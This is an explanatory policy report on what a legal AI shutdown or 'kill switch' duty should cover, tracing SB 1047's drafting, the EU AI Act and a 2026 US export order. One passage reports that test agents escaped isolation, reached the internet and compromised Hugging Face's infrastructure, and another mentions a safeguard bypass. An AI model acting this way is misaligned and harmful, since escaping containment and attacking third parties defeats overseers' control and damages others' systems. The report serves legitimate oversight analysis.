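# What Must Stop: Defining the Scope of a Legally Required AI Shutdown

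## What could a law mean by shutting an AI down?

An AI shutdown requirement is a law or company policy that requires someone to stop an AI system, or at least to be able to stop it. Politicians and journalists usually call the mechanism a kill switch. The term comes from industry, where refineries and chemical plants have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a kill switch as a way to rapidly shut down processes that people believe are contributing to an ongoing harmful event.

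Binding shutdown rules are still rare. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that defined "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, has not become law. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, write that lawmakers have left unclear what a kill switch would shut off, who would use it and when. In a factory, what to shut off is rarely in question, because one big switch turns off all the machines. For AI, the Berkeley researcher Mark Nitzberg told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

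### What exists when a model runs

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Weights on a disk do nothing until a company loads them onto servers with specialised chips and runs a computation called inference, which produces the model's answers. A popular service needs many copies, so the company loads the same weights onto many machines, often in several data centres, and other software sends each request to a copy with room for it. Switching off one server removes some capacity but leaves the service up, so "there's no single plug to pull," as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it.

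Even if a company switches off every server that answers customers, its training runs continue. A training run is a separate computation that creates or changes a model's weights and saves intermediate versions, so a company can be well into making its next model while the current one serves the public. Staff may also have separate access to the current model, or to a stronger one that the company has never released.

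Fine-tuned versions also remain usable. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training that adapts a model to some purpose. It produces either a new set of weights or a small add-on that loads together with the old ones. Neither depends on the original customer service, so anyone with the necessary files and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

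Shutdown is even harder to define for an agent, which is a model set up to act over many steps by running code, logging in to services and calling other software. Much of what an agent does happens on machines that belong to someone else. If it has started a program on a rented server, halting the model may not halt the program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the simple off-switch argument depends on people being able to identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Those conditions can hold for one model on known infrastructure, but they are much less likely to hold once several organisations are involved or other people and systems have already acted on the model's outputs.

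An incident in July 2026 showed that the company able to stop an attack by AI agents may not be the one able to shut the agents down. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally, with reduced safeguards. By Perez's account, some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, but it had no power over the agents themselves. OpenAI had that power but did not know it needed to use it until four days later, when it traced the intrusion to its own agents.

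### One developer, eight items

An invented example makes legal texts easier to compare. Suppose a developer's technology exists in eight places at once.

| Item | What exists | Who could stop it directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer service on the developer's own servers | The developer |
| 2 | A copy of the same model that a cloud company hosts | The cloud company, and the developer if it has kept the contractual or technical means |
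| 3 | Internal agents that the developer's staff use | The developer, apart from anything the agents have started on outside systems |
| 4 | A successor model in training | The developer, or the owner of the data centre if the developer rents one |
| 5 | A version that the developer has fine-tuned itself | The developer |
| 6 | A version that a customer has fine-tuned | The developer or the customer, depending on whose machines run it |
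| 7 | An older model with published weights | Each person or company that runs a downloaded copy |
| 8 | A stolen copy of the current model | The thief, or the owner of the machines it runs on, if anyone can find them |

Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a particular stopping point, and they note that this may not be the developer. A copy hosted in the cloud is an ordinary commercial example. Google's cloud platform offers models from Anthropic, a rival developer, and *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that an addendum to Google's terms sets out consent and revocation procedures for some of them. Under such terms, the developer and the host may both have some control over a shutdown.

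Shutting down a model is harder once its weights are published, because the developer cannot take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded, but it may not be hopeless. Running a large model for many users takes specialised chips, usually in centralised clusters that cost more than most people can afford, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that governments can still intervene at these clusters. A government could therefore address a shutdown order to the clusters' operators, although this would give the developer no new power over the copies.

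### The choices in a definition

The words "shut down" don't specify much on their own. *Shut down models*, an Amazon Web Services help page for cloud customers, uses them for a routine step that a user can take when a model is not in use, and that the system takes automatically after two hours of inactivity. Shutdown is far more final in the Australian government's technical standard for AI, where *Statement 41* calls for agencies to wipe servers and storage devices and end their cloud services so that no data remains.

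A drafter therefore has to say which activity must stop. This could be answering customers, all inference (including the staff's agents), or training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* discusses an option to shut down both training and inference. By contrast, a law that stops only "deployment", defined as offering a model to outsiders, would not stop the staff's agents or the training of the successor. A stop can also be partial. *Beyond Training* sets out four steps for a company that serves a model: slow down access, suspend a particular customer, retire a particular version, or terminate the whole platform. The lower steps spare innocent users, but they assume that the company knows which customer or version is causing the trouble.

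Which copies a rule covers and whose copies it covers are separate questions, and a rule can be broad on the first and narrow on the second. A rule that names one model and doesn't mention derivatives may miss the developer's own fine-tune, which is arguably a different model even though it is entirely in the developer's hands. Depending on how it defines control, a rule limited to copies the developer controls may miss the cloud copy, which is the same model held by someone else.

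A law could also specify how quickly an AI must be stopped. Axios reports that after the July incident, OpenAI began requiring responders to pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Compliance with a fixed limit like that is easy to check, and pausing an agent inside a test environment probably does little harm. But abruptly stopping a model that a hospital or a power company relies on could itself do damage, which is a reason to allow some delay or to require a backup.

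A shutdown needs a rule for when it ends as much as for when it begins. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing national security and a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, after the company had trained a filter that blocked that method. The government and Anthropic worked out a condition for restarting in this case, but Perez found that none of the forty instruments fully specifies how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

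Whether to keep the model's weights during a shutdown is a separate decision. A developer that keeps them can investigate what went wrong and restore the service later, but it can also secretly restart the model, and a thief can still steal the weights. Deleting the weights removes those risks for the deleted copies, but it also destroys evidence and leaves any other copies intact. The AI Kill Switch Act would have companies preserve the weights after a shutdown order, while the Australian instruction is to leave no data behind. The Act deals with an emergency and the Australian instruction with a planned retirement, and a law that said only "shut down" would leave a company to guess which situation it covered.

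Someone also has to verify compliance with a shutdown order. Outsiders can see that a public website has stopped answering, but they cannot easily see whether the same weights are still running for staff or whether a training run has halted. A shutdown that covers a company's internal activity therefore needs inspection, technical records or other evidence beyond the company's word. Feldgoise and colleagues list verification among the questions an official may have to answer when issuing a shutdown order, along with where the incident comes from, who owns the means of stopping it, and which measure would halt it with the least disruption.

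### Three kinds of duty

The same definition can serve three quite different legal duties.

A capability duty is a standing obligation to be able to shut a system down, whether or not anyone ever asks. The developer must build and maintain the means to do so before an emergency. In Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act describe its main requirement as a duty of this kind. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

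A shutdown order is an instruction from an authority to stop a particular system now. An authority can issue one even where no capability duty exists, but the resulting shutdown may then be broader than the order required, as in the Anthropic episode. The government's directive concerned only foreign nationals, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it could obey only by closing both models to everyone.

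A disclosure duty requires less than either. In its purest form, it would require a developer only to say whether it could shut its models down, and a developer that answered "no" would have complied. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law of this kind, although it covers much more than shutdown. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. *Artificial Intelligence*, a note from the law firm ZwillGen, lists full shutdown capability among the stricter requirements of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. Publication lets customers, journalists and regulators compare companies, which may create some pressure, but developers do not have to build a shutdown capability unless they have promised one in their own frameworks.

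Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, gave Hall a reason to doubt that a capability duty would be enough without a power to order shutdowns. Shutting down a system disrupts a company's operations and hurts its competitive position, so the company may lack the incentive to use a switch even if it was trivial to build. There is some broader evidence that both the duty and the power matter. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213 of them, and found no stop in roughly 80%. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, and a power to order shutdowns might supply it. For physical harms and for agents, the missing element was mostly technical, so an order would have done little without a capability duty. These are language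 models' judgments about what might have happened, so the split is suggestive at best.

### Too narrow to matter, too broad to obey

Whichever duty a legislature chooses, there are reasons to define it narrowly, covering few of the eight items, and reasons to define it broadly. A definition that covers only the customer service on the developer's own servers (item 1) is easy to meet. Vermeer told Hall that a cutoff switch at a local level is "probably technically trivial", and he thinks local interventions could be enough for the incidents so far. This supports modest rules, and closing the service would stop a criminal using it through an ordinary account. But a local intervention has to act where the trouble is. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a rule about customer access would not have affected them. Lawyers call such a rule under-inclusive because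 it misses cases that its purpose covers. The developer could comply in full while the same model went on working for its staff, in the cloud company's data centre and inside the fine-tuned versions.

A definition that covers all eight items fails for the opposite reason. The developer cannot reach into the computers of everyone who downloaded the older model, and it may have no idea where the stolen copy is. Shutting down such copies worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do", in Vermeer's words. If a regulator strictly enforced this duty, a developer would be in breach as soon as it published weights or someone stole them, so the rule would in effect ban open-weight models and penalize developers for being robbed. A legislature that wants such a ban should state it explicitly. The rule would also be too broad if it forced the closure of an older model that posed no danger. If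 the regulator instead chose not to enforce the duty, careful and careless developers would both be formally in breach, and neither would have much legal reason to prepare for the stops it could actually make.

Careful drafting is most useful for the items between these extremes: the cloud copy, the staff's agents, the successor in training and the two fine-tuned versions. A developer could stop many of these if it had arranged the contracts and controls beforehand, but whether the law requires it to stop them depends almost entirely on the wording.

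## How did California's SB 1047 define a full shutdown?

California's SB 1047 dealt with most of these middle items, and its drafters rewrote the definition of a full shutdown three times between February and August 2024. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7 to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million of damage. It would have required developers of the largest models to build "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, called this a "kill switch".

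### From anyone's machines to the developer's own models

Wiener's first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping the operation of a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models". The model had to stop on every computer and storage device "within custody, control, or possession of a person", including rented ones. A derivative model was any copy, modified or not, or any combination of the model with other software.

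The shutdown definition covered the machines of "a person" without specifying which person, and the bill defined a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. If the term meant the developer, the duty covered only machines the developer owned or rented, but if it meant anyone, the developer had to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop. The April 16 text, by then titled the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the same wording.

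Supporters of open-source AI objected that only developers of closed models could meet such a duty (MultiState, *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*). Wiener replied that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession (Transformer, *Wiener*), and he promised an amendment to make this clear.

The California Legislature's June 5 amendment counted only the machines of the original model's developer or of a company operating a large computing cluster. It also excluded any model obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated, which roughly describes the standard licence that anyone can accept for a downloadable model. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the bill had meant this all along. But customers of an online service also usually accept standard terms without negotiating, so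 the exclusion could arguably have removed the developer's own online service from a full shutdown.

The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quoted that complaint and proposed a new definition for its June 18 hearing. The new definition went into the bill on June 20, and full shutdown now meant stopping "any of the following": the training of a covered model, a covered model, and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". This was the first version to mention training. The committee wanted to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control and to let developers build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of the model itself.

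The committee closed two other gaps at the same time. Earlier drafts exempted derivative models from most duties even if the original developer owned them, so a developer could have copied its model onto different hardware and treated the copy as exempt. Earlier drafts also excused a developer from the shutdown duty if it concluded that its model could not cause mass harm. The committee removed this exemption, so every covered model then needed a shutdown capability.

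The new definition also had two problems, which remained in the California Legislature's July 3 text. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" item on the list, so a developer could argue that halting a training run was enough while the finished model kept answering customers. The words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. The next amendments, which the Assembly printed on August 19, fixed both problems. The text in thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* shows "any" replaced by "all" and the control limit added to the covered model.

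It is unclear who asked for these last corrections. Thezvi credits Anthropic with many of the August amendments, and Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* quotes Wiener as saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments". Neither Wiener's statement nor thezvi's list of the main changes mentions the shutdown definition.

Under the California Legislature's final text, a full shutdown required stopping "the training of a covered model", any "covered model controlled by a developer", and all derivatives that a developer controls. *Regulating the Future* (2024), a note the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote after the veto, describes this as a halt to all operations of the models a developer controls, including further training.

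### Which models and which versions counted

The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer estimated the cost, and the estimate had to be reasonable. The cost requirement was added on June 5. Before then, a model could qualify by meeting the computing threshold or by performing about as well as models that did. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amount, apart from adjustments for inflation.

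These were high thresholds for 2024. The Assembly privacy committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the required computing power. A shutdown duty limited to covered models would have left out every smaller model, regardless of how it behaved.

The final text defined a covered model derivative as a copy of a covered model in one of four conditions:

- unmodified
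- modified after training in some way other than fine-tuning
- fine-tuned, within limits on computing power and cost
- combined with other software

The third condition was the hardest to draft, because the drafters had to decide when a fine-tuned version becomes someone else's model. In the bill's first version, every fine-tuned version counted as a derivative, because only an "entirely independently trained" model did not. On June 5 the drafters set a limit of 25 percent of the computing power used for the original, and on June 20 they changed it to 3 × 10^25 operations. In August they added a second limit, a cost of more than $10 million. A company that passed both limits with one fine-tuned version would have become the developer of a new covered model, with its own duty to be able to shut it down. Below either limit, responsibility was supposed to stay with the original developer. *SB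 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an explanation of the amended bill, states that someone who fine-tunes with less than $10 million of computing power has no obligations.

People could try to evade a fixed threshold by splitting one large fine-tuning job into several small ones. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says ordinary legal principles would stop people from coordinating their runs to do this.

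The $10 million threshold had a more basic drafting problem. The August drafters used the same phrase, a cost that "exceeds ten million dollars", to define both new covered models and fine-tuned derivatives. The phrase worked as intended for new covered models but had the opposite effect for derivatives, because a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if it used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned version costing $2 million was neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative.

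This would have mattered because most fine-tuning takes very little computing power by comparison. The privacy committee cited a claim by OpenAI that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which it put at roughly 200,000 tokens (small pieces of text). According to a leaked and possibly unreliable figure, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens.

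A court would probably have tried to correct the mistake. The California Legislature's August 22 text instructed courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Nearly any fine-tuned model in use is also "combined with other software", which would have made it a derivative anyway. But a developer that wanted to leave its fine-tuned versions out of a shutdown could still have argued from the bill's wording that they weren't covered.

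### When to stop, and how fast

The bill did not define "promptly". It required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, but it set no deadline for a shutdown and prescribed no method. This let each company design a shutdown that suited its own systems. It also meant that the first dispute over whether, for example, six hours was prompt enough would probably have come after something had gone wrong.

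SB 1047 required each developer to write, in advance, a safety and security protocol that described in detail "the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". In the February version, these were the conditions that would "require" one. The final wording perhaps sounds more voluntary, but another clause obliged the developer to carry out its protocol as written, so a company could not simply ignore a condition it had named. The weakness was that the company chose the conditions. It had to take reasonable care in writing the protocol, and the state's attorney general could ask to see the whole document, but the company could redact the public version to remove trade secrets and anything that might endanger public safety.

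The bill also dealt with the risk that a sudden shutdown causes harm. A clause added in the August amendments required developers to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It mentioned the shutdown of "particular covered model derivatives", which suggests the drafters were thinking of specialised versions used by, say, a power company. A developer could probably have relied on the clause to justify giving such a customer some warning. However, the clause did not require warnings or backup systems, and it gave no guidance for cases where stopping a model and leaving it running were both dangerous.

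According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, early versions of the bill would also have let the attorney general ask a court to order a full shutdown, or even the deletion of the model and its weights, in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The August amendments simplified these remedies, and the section-by-section summary refers only to injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. A judge could presumably still have ordered a shutdown through an injunction. But no version let an official order one without going to court, so in an emergency the state would have depended on the developer's own protocol or on how quickly a court could act.

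### The objection about downloaded models

The privacy committee wrote that the shutdown requirement had been a source of "constant consternation" among open-source developers. They argued that a duty to stop every copy of a model would amount to a ban on publishing its weights. When someone downloads the weights, the developer loses control of that copy "by design", as a critic quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) put it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents expected companies like Meta to close their models, which would leave startups that could not afford to train their own with nothing to build on.

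This was a serious objection to the February text, because "a person" could mean anyone. It is much weaker against the final text, because a downloaded copy is a derivative and the developer had to stop only the derivatives it controlled. According to the section-by-section summary, copies of a published model that other people use are outside the developer's control, so the developer has no duty to shut them down. The privacy committee had already told the open-source community in June that it could "rest easy". Yet on August 19, two months after the committee had limited the duty, the critic in THE Journal was still describing it as a duty to halt "all derivative models".

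The amendment did less to address the other half of the Chamber of Commerce's complaint, that developers might be liable for uses "over which they have no control". A developer could still be responsible for what a copy of its model did, even if it did not have to shut that copy down. In thezvi's reading of the August text, if someone slightly modified an open model and caused a catastrophe, the original developer could still be liable, but only if its own lack of reasonable care had caused or materially enabled the harm. Companies could reasonably worry about this liability even if the bill had no shutdown requirement.

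Under the amendment, no one would have had to shut down a downloaded model, but the model would have posed the same risk to the public. Thezvi supported the bill and thought its critics had misread the definition, but conceded that being unable to shut down an open model if the need arose "could still be a pretty big real world problem". Thezvi also described the limit as a special exemption for open models. That seems fair in one respect, because a developer that published its weights would have had to be able to stop a smaller share of the copies in use than a competitor that kept its weights private.

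The bill addressed this problem mainly by restricting release. A developer could not make a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and the developer's tests had to consider how others might modify the model. A duty at release is sensible because publication is the developer's last chance to prevent those copies from existing, but it depends on the developer finding the danger beforehand. If someone discovered the danger a month after release, the shutdown definition would not have helped with the copies already downloaded, although the bill did place a separate duty on operators of large computing clusters.

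### The final text and the eight items

If the current model and its successor both pass the computing and cost tests, the final definition applies to the eight items as follows.

| Item | Did the developer have to be able to stop it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Customer service | Yes |
| 2. Copy hosted by a cloud company | Only if the developer controlled it |
| 3. Internal agents | Yes, but not separate programs that they had started elsewhere |
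| 4. Successor in training | Yes |
| 5. Developer's own fine-tuned version | Almost certainly intended, but doubtful on a literal reading if the fine-tuning cost $10 million or less |
| 6. Customer's fine-tuned version | Perhaps, if it ran under the developer's control; no, if the customer ran it independently |
| 7. Older model with published weights | Not the copies that others ran |
| 8. Stolen copy | No |

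The bill handled internal use well because its definition depended on whether a model was operating, regardless of whether customers or staff were using it. It would have covered the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026, if their models were large enough to fall under the bill.

A full shutdown also clearly included stopping training. The developer had to be able to stop both its current model and the successor, but it was unclear whether an emergency caused by the current model would require stopping the successor's training run too. The February text referred to a full shutdown "of the covered model", which suggests one model at a time. The final text dropped those words from the duty and mentioned the training of "a covered model", which could be read either way. In practice, the answer would probably have depended on the developer's protocol.

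The cloud copy shows the problem with leaving "controlled" undefined. The June 5 text named the operators of computing clusters, so it would have covered the copy unless the licence exclusion applied. Under the final text, coverage depended on the arrangement between the two companies. A developer that could revoke the host's access or disable the copy remotely would have found it hard to deny having control. A developer that had handed over the weights without keeping such powers could plausibly have said that only the host controlled the copy. The definition did not require developers to retain control when they made these deals, so a developer could have reduced its shutdown duty by negotiating a contract that gave it less power over the copy.

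A customer's fine-tuned version raises the same question, but the $10 million threshold also matters. If the customer fine-tuned the model through the developer's own service and the result ran on the developer's servers, the developer had control in any ordinary sense, and the only doubt came from the drafting mistake about cheap fine-tuning. If the customer ran the version on its own machines, the original developer did not have to be able to stop it. The customer had no shutdown duty either, unless it had passed both fine-tuning thresholds and become a developer itself. Most customers would have fallen far below both, so no developer had to be able to stop a typical fine-tuned version running on a customer's own machines.

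The bill might not have applied to the older model if its training had fallen below the thresholds. If it was a covered model, the developer had to be able to stop any copies that it ran itself. The shutdown duty did not extend to the stolen copy, but the bill required developers to take reasonable security precautions against unauthorized access and to report any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

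### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the amended version 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He did not cite the shutdown definition as a reason for the veto, but his objections bear indirectly on shutdown. The duty applied only to covered models and their derivatives, so if cost is a poor guide to danger, a developer could have had a perfect shutdown capability for its largest model and none for a cheaper one that caused harm.

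After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to work on "workable guardrails", a phrase quoted in a press release from Wiener's office (California Senate District 11). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law without a full-shutdown requirement, and California legislators returned to the idea in 2026. Because SB 1047 never took effect, no court has had to decide when a copy is "controlled by a developer".

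## What can existing law already order to stop?

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. One rule requires some AI systems to have a stop procedure, and another lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, have a model taken off the European market. The Act has no single definition of a shutdown.

The Act treats systems and models differently. A system is an application that people use, such as software that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, and companies build it into many systems. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops and supplies a system or model, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

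### Halting one system in Europe

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This requirement applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI inside some regulated products, such as medical devices.

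The "safe state" requirement addresses the harm that a sudden stop can cause. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, so a safe halt might mean lowering the load first. For software that ranks job applicants, a safe state may only mean leaving the applications for a person to read. The Act leaves providers to decide what a safe state is for each system. It also requires the procedure only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that some systems don't need one.

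Article 14 creates only a small capability duty. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system uses the developer's model from the eight-item example. If the bank's staff press the stop button, the bank's system halts, but the model keeps answering everyone else, including other banks. This suits a malfunction in one workplace but would do little about a model that is dangerous wherever it runs.

Article 20 goes further by requiring providers to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if they have reason to think it breaks the Act. Article 3 defines a withdrawal as any measure aiming to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure aiming to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable its use. A withdrawal therefore protects future customers but leaves existing ones with working copies, which a recall would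 address. National regulators can order either one and set a deadline, according to the unofficial copy of the Act on Springlex.

Both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do, whether or not it succeeds. A provider can therefore recall even software that customers have downloaded. If it tells every customer to delete the software and stops supporting it, it has arguably carried out a recall, even if some customers ignore the message. But this means a recall could be legally complete while many copies are still running.

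Articles 14 and 20 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed most high-risk rules a few days beforehand. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Until then, the Act does not require any provider to supply a stop button.

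### Taking a model off the European market

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site that covered the negotiations over the 2026 amendment, reports that the amendment left August 2, 2026 as the start date for enforcing the rules on these models, so this power applies today.

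If a provider ignores a request, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 also gives the Commission broad discretion to act wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first hold talks with the provider. If the provider of one of the riskiest models offers during those talks to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and close the matter.

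The process could be slow in an emergency because providers have procedural rights, which the Act borrows from general EU product law, according to a recital on Springlex. Providers normally get at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, although the authority can skip this step if the matter is urgent.

The wording of Article 93 also leaves a gap, because it applies "withdrawal" and "recall" to models, while Article 3 defines those terms only for AI systems. The definitions carry over easily to a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can disable its use by switching off access. It is much less clear what a recall of published weights would involve. The Commission would presumably have to settle for an end to official downloads and a request that users delete their copies.

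It is also doubtful whether the power reaches training or internal use. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines making a model available on the market as commercially supplying it for others to use or distribute in the EU, even free of charge. A company that lets its own staff use a model is not obviously supplying it to a market, and it has not yet supplied a model that is still in training. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

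The Commission might also be able to reach training runs and the staff's agents through a separate part of Article 93. This lets it request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. Article 55 requires providers of those models to deal with systemic risks from their development and use as well as their release, so the Commission could argue that a pause is such a measure. A provider would probably reply that the exemption for development protects it. The Commission's argument would be stronger if the staff were using a model already on sale.

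The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers these activities more clearly. Providers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk who sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, supplying or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures before continuing, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. This commitment covers both training and internal use. But each provider judges the risks using criteria from its own safety framework, and the code does not specify how quickly a provider must stop or which copies of the model the stop must cover.

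### What American states left out

California's SB 53 came close to including a much milder rule about shutdown. In July 2025, Senator Wiener agreed to an amendment that would have required large developers to publish whether they could "promptly shut down copies of foundation models owned and controlled by the large developer". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, stressed that the amendment required only disclosure.

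Having learned from the fight over SB 1047, the committee applied the question only to developers that kept control, explaining that nobody could fully shut down an open-weight model "under any circumstance". However, "owned and controlled" is arguably narrower than "controlled" in SB 1047's final text. A developer that ran a model under licence from another company might have controlled its copies without owning the model, and so could have left them out of its answer.

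The amendment did not become law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed by the governor on September 29, 2025, does not mention shutting down a model. The nearest provision requires a large developer to publish its approach to "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". A developer could describe a shutdown plan there, but it could instead describe a plan to investigate and notify the authorities. SB 53 is therefore a disclosure law that does not require developers to disclose whether they have a shutdown plan.

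SB 53 does give some legal force to developers' own promises. A large developer must follow its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework promised to halt a model in certain conditions, breaking that promise would violate the law. This may give developers a reason to promise less. The framework must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of that risk. But neither duty lets California order the staff's agents to stop.

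New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has no shutdown duty either. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but it did not require them to be able to stop a model after release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, with duties to publish a framework and report incidents. It takes effect in January 2027.

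As introduced, the bill that became Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted version instead requires a risk management policy, which could include a manual override but does not have to. The act's main purpose is to restrain the state government, which must show a compelling interest before it restricts the private use of computing. This might make it harder for Montana to order a shutdown.

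### The Commerce Department's order of June 12

The largest test of existing law came from export controls, which were not written for AI shutdowns. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days after the release, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

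Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the letter as an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models to any foreign country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, quotes the main sentence, which begins "Until further notice". The letter was somewhat narrower than Anthropic's summary because export rules do not count permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons.

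Officials call this an "is informed" letter. It notifies one company that it now needs a licence, and takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world had no precedent.

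Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by midnight (R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*). It also asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). Even some analysts at the National Security Agency learned that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

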